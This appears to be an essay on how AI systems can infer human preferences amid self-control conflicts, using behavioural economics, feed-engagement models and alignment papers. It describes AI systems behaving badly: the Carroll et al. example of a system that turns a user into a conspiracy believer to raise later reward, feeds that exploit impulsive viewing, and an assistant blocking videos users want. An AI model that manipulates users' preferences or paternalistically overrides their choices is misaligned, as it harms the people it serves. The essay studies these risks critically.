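Asking her again without the anchor wouldn't settle how much she values the bottle, because that would be just one more setting, and shoppers nearly always have some price in mind. Bernheim and Rangel's reason for discarding choices doesn't clearly apply either, since she can see the bottle and the price perfectly well. The most natural conclusion is that she had no exact valuation before someone asked for one.

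If so, a model of error that subtracts the effect of the anchor will produce a figure, say $17, that never matched any preference she had. The figure could still be useful. Infante and colleagues compare such figures to the choices an economist makes when mapping unemployment. Some people have two homes and some have none, so the economist has to put them somewhere, but shouldn't claim to have discovered where they really live. An assistant buying wine for her could likewise use $17 without claiming to have discovered her true preference.

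Nora's conflict is different because it follows a regular pattern, which she can describe herself, and doesn't depend on an arbitrary number. That makes it more plausible that she has a stable wish for the assistant to find, though the anchoring experiment gives reason to doubt that the wish has an exact strength.

### Writing the assumption down

Armstrong and Mindermann respond to their proof by proposing to build normative assumptions into the system. One such assumption might be that what a person says calmly and repeatedly about her own habits reflects her reward function. Given Nora's repeated statements, this leaves only one of the five explanations of her behaviour, in which she prefers not to smoke but gives in at the bar. A different assumption, that people want whatever they choose when it is in front of them, leaves the explanation in which she wants to do exactly what she does.

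Neither assumption is more scientific than the other. Stating an assumption lets Nora, or anyone else, see it and object. The Boltzmann planner also contains an assumption about what counts as an error, but a programmer can use the planner for years without noticing it.

The choice also affects what counts as manipulation. Armstrong and Mindermann use planners and rewards to define when a system is manipulating someone or overriding her preferences. It does so when it pushes her towards situations in which her behaviour serves her reward function very badly. If Nora prefers not to smoke, an assistant that books a table at the bar fits this definition. If she prefers to smoke and wrongly holds back at home, an assistant that encourages quiet evenings in fits it instead. So a system can't check whether it is manipulating her until somebody has decided what she wants.

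### Aiming at something other than preferences

Tan Zhi-Xuan and co-authors argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that preferences are the wrong target. In their view, a ranking of outcomes leaves out much of what people value and why, and people often construct their preferences from those values as they go. They propose that an AI system follow standards suited to its social role, such as assistant, and that the people it affects negotiate those standards.

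This fits how people already treat professionals. A pharmacist who sells Nora nicotine gum follows rules about what to ask, what to explain and when to refuse, without first working out Nora's reward function. The people who write those rules still have to decide how much a customer's stated wish should count against what the customer does, so they face part of the same disagreement when they negotiate. But they can settle it openly and for a whole class of cases, without claiming to know what any particular customer really wants.

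The table applies each proposal to Nora, who says that she wants to quit and smokes whenever she is at the bar.

| Proposal | What it concludes about her | What a helper could do |
|---|---|---|
| Bernheim and Rangel, counting every choice | Neither smoking nor abstaining at the bar is better for her | Leave the decision to her |
| Bernheim and Rangel, discarding choices at the bar | Abstaining is better for her | Help her stick to what she chose at noon |
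| Preference purification | Abstaining, if complete self-control is part of the standard | Steer her away from the bar |
| Infante and colleagues | She may have no settled preference, though repeated attempts to quit would suggest one | Offer her ways to quit and respect what she chooses |
| Armstrong and Mindermann, trusting calm statements | She prefers not to smoke | Keep cigarettes away from her at the bar |
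| Armstrong and Mindermann, trusting choices in the moment | She wants to smoke at the bar and not at home | Leave her alone |
| Zhi-Xuan and co-authors | Her preference isn't the thing to look for | Do what the agreed standards for the helper's role require when someone asks for help with quitting |

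## What an AI system should do while the readings conflict

Nora's friends can put off deciding what to make of her smoking, but a recommendation feed always has to show its user something next. A program picks the feed's posts or videos for each person, usually by predicting what she will click on or keep watching, so every pick acts on an inferred preference. *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) cites figures of 3.8 billion social media users and average use of 2.5 hours a day per person with internet access, so a wrong inference affects many people.

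### Longer visits, smaller benefits

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) shows that a company that cared only about its users' happiness could still serve them badly if it judged their happiness by how long they stayed. People who dislike feeds often blame advertising, since a company that sells advertisements earns more the longer its users stay, but this problem could arise without that incentive. The paper compares the company to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips and kindly refills it, when the guest was hoping that someone would take the bowl away.

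Their model gives each user a reflective self and an impulsive self. Suppose Ruth opens a video app. While she still wants to watch, each video is worth v to her reflective self, and the time it takes would be worth W to her elsewhere. After each video there is a chance q that she still wants another. Once she has had enough, further videos are worth nothing to her. But each video also has a chance m of catching her impulsive self, in which case the next one starts before she has thought about leaving. Kleinberg and colleagues call this quality moreishness. On average,

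videos watched = 1/(1 − q) + m/(1 − m)

benefit to her = (v − W)/(1 − q) − mW/(1 − m).

The first term in each line covers the videos she wants, and the second covers the ones she watches after she has had enough. The table uses v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.9.

| Moreishness (m) | Videos she wants | Videos after that | Total | Benefit to her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 1 | 11 | 9 |
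| 0.8 | 10 | 4 | 14 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 9 | 19 | 1 |
| 0.95 | She doesn't open the app | | 0 | 0 |

An engineer who saw only the totals would think the app was steadily improving, until Ruth suddenly deleted it. In the last row she foresees a loss and stays away, like the sophisticated woman who never joined the gym. The company can't tell her apart from someone who finds the videos dull.

Visits are longest at m ≈ 0.91, where they average 20 videos and her benefit is zero. The company could also have reached an average of 20 by finding videos that held her interest for longer. With q = 0.95 and m = 0, she watches 20 videos and her benefit is 20.

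Removing everything moreish would also be a mistake, because what appeals to the impulsive self is often more enjoyable too. Suppose livelier editing raises m and also raises the value of each video, so that v = 2 + m. Ruth's benefit then climbs from 10 to a peak of about 14.7 at m ≈ 0.68, and falls to zero at m ≈ 0.95, where her visits are longest. Engagement is therefore a good guide to her benefit only up to the peak, after which it is misleading.

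The difficulty would remain if someone else ran the feed. Kleinberg and colleagues imagine a browser extension that sells no advertising and reorders the feed for the user's benefit. If the extension can observe only her activity, it will also favour whatever keeps her watching. A restaurant knows the nutritional content of its dishes, but a feed company rarely observes how much a video benefited the user.

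Kleinberg and colleagues count the reflective self's preferences as the person's actual ones. Readers who sided with Emily when she left her doctorate on impulse may hesitate to agree. Ruth's reflective self might have a joyless idea of how she should spend an evening, in which case some of the "extra" videos would be good for her. We also can't tell from the model how often real feeds are in the bad part of the range, and finding out takes an experiment.

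### How much use people would rather avoid

In 2020 Allcott and colleagues used Facebook and Instagram ads to recruit about 2,000 American adults with Android phones. Participants installed an app that recorded their screen time. The study focused on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, which participants found especially tempting.

The researchers offered a random group of people $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Separately, they gave a random group a tool for setting daily limits on each app. When someone reached a limit, the app closed, and she usually couldn't override it immediately. Any change she made to the limit took effect only from the next day.

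The payments cut use by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. After the payments stopped, the group still used the apps 19 minutes less a day for the first three weeks and 12 minutes less for the next three. This suggests that using the apps is partly a habit, as smoking is in Becker and Murphy's model. Participants predicted this lasting effect quite accurately. Unlike the smokers in that model, though, they hardly cut down when they learned in advance that the payments were coming.

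The limit tool cut use by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over twelve weeks. Nobody paid participants to set limits, but 78% set ones that constrained them. Far fewer of the Philippine smokers accepted their savings contract, though they had to risk money and the app users didn't. People without the tool repeatedly underestimated how much they would use the apps, but by about 6 minutes a day, or 4%, so they were only slightly naive.

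Allcott and colleagues then estimated how much use would fall if people had no self-control problems. The 22 minutes are the immediate effect. Using less today also weakens the habit, so use would keep falling. In their model, the total drop eventually reaches 48 minutes a day, or 31%.

That figure assumes that the limit tool removed the whole self-control problem. If the tool removed only part, the true share is higher. The calculation also assumes that use falls linearly as its price rises and that habits fade by a constant proportion each period. The participants were volunteers in the early months of the pandemic, and the model leaves out how one person's posting draws in her friends. The measured effect may also be too large because the surveys guided people through setting limits that matched the screen time they had called ideal. Allcott and colleagues expect that the tool alone would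 have done less.

An observer could accept all of this and still reject the conclusion, because Allcott and colleagues define a self-control problem as using more today than one would have chosen in advance. The 31% therefore depends on treating the advance choice as the real preference. Their survey results provide some support for doing so. The people they paid reported better concentration and less distraction, but changes in happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety and depression were too small to distinguish from zero.

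Allcott, Gentzkow and Song present the experiment again in a policy brief, *Digital addiction* (2026). In its online summary, they attribute about a third of social media use to digital addiction. The brief's evidence dates from 2020 and doesn't cover TikTok, so the share for a present-day video feed could be quite different.

### Serving, blocking and offering a lock

Suppose an assistant controls Ruth's feed, and she watches videos in bed for an hour every night. Let u be the probability that this habit is unwanted, meaning she would be better off without it by whatever standard the designers chose. The assistant can keep serving the videos, block them after eleven, or offer Ruth a lock she can set herself.

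| Action | If she wants the habit | If she doesn't | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serve | 4 | −4 | 4 − 8u |
| Block | −4 | 3 | 7u − 4 |
| Offer a lock | 3.5 | 2 | 3.5 − 1.5u |

If Ruth is content, the offer is a small nuisance that leaves her 0.5 worse off. If she isn't, the lock helps her somewhat less than a block would, perhaps because she sets it too loosely.

Serving beats offering the lock only if 4 − 8u is more than 3.5 − 1.5u, so u must be below about 0.08. Blocking beats offering the lock only if 7u − 4 is more than 3.5 − 1.5u, so u must be above about 0.88. Between those values, the assistant should offer the lock. It doesn't need a good estimate of u, because offering the lock is the best action whether u is 1/12 or 7/8.

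As a rough illustration, suppose the 31% from the experiment is the chance that a given hour of watching is unwanted. The lock is then worth about 3.0 and serving about 1.5. Blocking is worth about −1.8 because it would mostly take away hours that people wanted.

### Users who decline the lock

The lock helps only those who use it, and naive people tend to decline such offers. Let d be the share of people with an unwanted habit who decline. They keep watching, which is worth −4, so the offer's average value to people with an unwanted habit falls from 2 to 2 − 6d.

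| Share who decline (d) | Value of the offer if the habit is unwanted | The lock is the best choice when u is between |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0.08 and 0.88 |
| 0.5 | −1 | 0.14 and 0.65 |
| 0.9 | −3.4 | 0.45 and 0.54 |
| 1 | −4 | Never |

If everyone declines, the offer is just a nuisance. The assistant then has to choose between serving and blocking, and the choice changes at u ≈ 0.53. Near that value, it needs a precise estimate of u, which it hardly needed before.

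A refusal is weak evidence that a person is content with the habit. Suppose u starts at 0.5, and everyone who is content declines, as do half of the people with an unwanted habit. Then a third of those who decline have an unwanted habit. If everyone with an unwanted habit also declines, a refusal provides no evidence either way.

One response is to switch the lock on by default and let Ruth turn it off from the next day, as in the experiment. A naive user expects to stop before the lock closes the app, so she sees no need to add a lock or to remove one. When it does close the app, she wants it gone that night, but she can only remove it from the next day, when she again expects to stop in time. Suppose the default lock is worth 3 to people who want the habit, who have the trouble of turning it off, and 2 to the rest. It then beats both serving and blocking when u is between about 0.14 and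 0.88, even if every user with an unwanted habit is naive.

US Senator Josh Hawley introduced a similar proposal in 2019. His bill would have made companies set a default limit of 30 minutes a day on social media, and would have banned endless scrolling and automatic playing of the next video. But the calculation leaves out that defaults reveal very little about what people want. Employees mostly stayed in whichever pension arrangement their company had chosen, so if Ruth leaves the lock on, the assistant will have changed her evenings but can't conclude that she wants the lock.

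### Reminders and discounting

A reminder restricts people less than a lock and doesn't require them to sign up for a commitment. A health app might remind someone to do her physiotherapy exercises and point out that they will get her back to her favourite sport. The app should send the reminder only when she wouldn't exercise without it, so it has to predict how she weighs the future.

Moore, Nofshin and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Hyperbolic Discounting Matters for Reinforcement Learning Interventions*, ask whether such a program needs to model hyperbolic discounting, which is much harder to compute with than the exponential kind. They consider it worse to miss a reminder that she needed than to send one that she didn't. They prove that, in a simplified setting, a program never misses a needed reminder if it treats her as an exponential discounter with

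γ = 1/(1 + k)

and assumes that reminders work fully.

Suppose k = 1, so that γ = 0.5. Recovery is worth 1 to her and is two steps away, while television is available now. As a hyperbolic discounter, she values recovery at 1/3 ≈ 0.33, so she needs a reminder whenever television is worth more than that. The program's exponential model puts that value at 0.5² = 0.25, so it sends a reminder whenever television is worth more than 0.25. She gets a reminder whenever she needs one, and the only unnecessary reminders come when television is worth between 0.25 and 0.33. A program using an older rule, γ = e^(−k), or about 0.37 here, would send unnecessary reminders whenever television is worth between 0.14 and 0.33.

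Moore and colleagues then tested the idea on simulated people who discounted hyperbolically. The program also had to learn where each action led. The exponential version did better than approximations of the correct hyperbolic one, because the hyperbolic version was more sensitive to errors in what it had learned. The hyperbolic version predicted people's valuations more accurately on the whole but more often failed to give reminders they needed. When it was given correct information about where actions led, it did as well as the best possible program.

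So a program can send good reminders with a wrong model of discounting if it errs on the safe side. This doesn't extend to inferring what someone wants, because Moore and colleagues' program didn't have to infer that recovery is worth more to her than television. They built that assumption in. They suggest that a simple exponential model might also be enough for inferring rewards, but Skalse and Abate's proof that a tiny mistake about discounting can badly distort an inferred reward is a reason for caution. The simulated people also never changed their plans, so the study doesn't cover commitment devices.

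The method needs an estimate of k, which Moore and colleagues suggest getting from a questionnaire about choosing between money now and money later. In the earlier study of imaginary money, distrust made people look more impatient. The app would therefore set γ too low for a distrustful user and remind her more often than she needs.

### Feeds that change what people want

Ruth's value for u assumes that the assistant's choices don't affect what she wants. The experiment with payments suggests otherwise, since three weeks of lower use led people to use the apps less afterwards. A feed can also change people's opinions and interests, and a program that gets higher scores from users who are easier to please has an incentive to make users easier to please.

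In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) model a person whose reward function can change, including through the system's actions. In one example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. The first day is worth −100 to him but turns him into a believer, after which each day is worth 100 to him. If doing nothing is worth 0, ten days of conspiracy theories add up to −100 + 900 = 800. A system that maximises the sum of each day's reward, as Bob judges it that day, will therefore convert him, even though at the start he would want it never to show him conspiracy theories, even if he came to like them. Carroll and colleagues argue that feeds trained to maximise long-run engagement have roughly this objective.

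Asking Bob afterwards doesn't show which choice was better, because he will approve of either one. If the system converts him, he will be glad to have seen the conspiracy theories, and if it doesn't, he will be glad to have been spared them. Derek, whom Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, will instead wish that his assistant had chosen differently, whatever it does. His greatest ambition is to be a poet, and the assistant could motivate him to become one, but he would then dislike living as a poet.

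The assistant could instead rely on the person's original preferences. That protects Bob if the system starts serving him before he becomes a conspiracy theorist, but if it starts afterwards, it will keep him one. Carroll and colleagues also imagine Charlie, who starts using a therapy chatbot while he still endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. A chatbot that served his original preferences would encourage those patterns, though he might otherwise have come to question them. Huck's original conscience would have been a poor guide for the same reason.

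The system could instead plan only for the near future, so that it has no reason to accept Bob's bad first day for the sake of the later ones. Carroll and colleagues find that this helps only partly, because short-term planning can create incentives for other kinds of influence. They compare eight definitions of what it means to serve someone whose preferences change, including one that rewards influence only when it is unambiguously desirable. Each definition either leads to influence that people wouldn't want or is so cautious that the system would often do nothing.

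You can't tell good influence from bad by the numbers alone. The arithmetic would be the same if the conspiracy theories were piano lessons from a good teacher, which Bob hated on the first day and loved from then on. Most people would feel differently about the two cases because of how the change came about and whether Bob would have agreed to it.

A system could therefore give weight to later approval only if the person had agreed beforehand to that kind of change, knew what the system was doing, and could stop it. Bob's later approval could pass this test for the piano but would fail it for the conspiracy theories. The test is too strict for some people, since Huck would never have agreed to let anyone try to change his conscience. But a feed company that can change millions of people's interests deserves less benefit of the doubt than Huck's friend does.

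### Instructions and intentions

People don't always say what they mean. In *Why We Need Fallible Humans in AI Alignment*, Horter imagines coming home, telling a robot carrying a heavy bag of groceries to "just toss it wherever", and watching it throw the bag at the wall. She describes a project in which a robot that suspects a mistake uses a language model to guess what the person meant, and can then check with them. If someone asks it to load the dishwasher and some of the dishes would break, it can ask before going ahead.

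Horter and three co-authors studied what people want from robots in such cases in *Should Robots Comply with Our Instructions or Intentions?*, presented at a 2026 conference on human-robot interaction. According to their summary in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, people in some circumstances prefer a machine to follow the intention behind their words over the literal request.

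This is easy to accept for the groceries, because the person has one intention and her words express it badly. If the robot asks, she will correct herself at once. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, Alice has health problems and tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. She later tells it to forget that and order her a burger. Both instructions are clear, and she meant both. Asking her which one should count would lead to the same regress as asking Nora.

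Horter and her co-authors acknowledge that reinterpreting what people say risks paternalism, but say their method for chatbots does so only where long-running psychological experiments have shown that people choose less rationally. Their main example is a puzzle about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about discrimination. Most people think she is more likely to be a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. A system that discounts this answer doesn't override anyone's wishes, since the person was trying to get the probability right. This defence doesn't apply to Alice's burger or Ruth's videos, where no rule of logic shows which choice was the mistake.

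### Paternalism and exploitation

An assistant that blocks Ruth's videos could be accused of paternalism, because it puts someone else's view of her interests above what she does. If it keeps showing them, it could be accused of exploiting a weakness she would rather not have. It can't avoid both accusations by doing nothing, because a feed has to show videos in some order, and an order that ignores her weakness may still cater to it. Kleinberg and colleagues' well-meaning company does this without intending to exploit her.

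The example scores the two mistakes as equally bad, at −4 each. Someone who worries most about paternalism might put wrongly blocking Ruth at −12, and someone who worries most about exploitation might put serving a habit she doesn't want at −12. If everyone who needs the lock accepts it, the two mostly agree, because both would offer it anywhere in the original range. The first would now offer it up to u ≈ 0.94 before resorting to a block, and the second would start offering it at u ≈ 0.03.

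Naive users are what divides them. Suppose half of the people with an unwanted habit decline the lock, and u = 0.6.

| Action | Value to the critic of paternalism | Value to the critic of exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| Serve | −0.8 | −5.6 |
| Block | −3.0 | 0.2 |
| Offer a lock | 0.8 | −1.6 |

The critic of paternalism offers the lock and accepts that some people will refuse it and be worse off. The critic of exploitation blocks the videos for everyone, including the 40% who want them. More evidence about Ruth could lead the two critics to agree by moving u towards 0 or 1, but at u = 0.6 they disagree about which mistake is worse, and her viewing history can't settle that.

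The assistant can still try to reduce the number of people who decline the lock out of naivety. It could ask Ruth each morning how long she means to watch that night, show her after a week how far she overshot, and then offer the lock again. Allcott and colleagues' participants kept underestimating their use even after a reminder of their recent totals, so this won't persuade everyone. But if Ruth declined again, she would at least have seen her forecasts and her record first.
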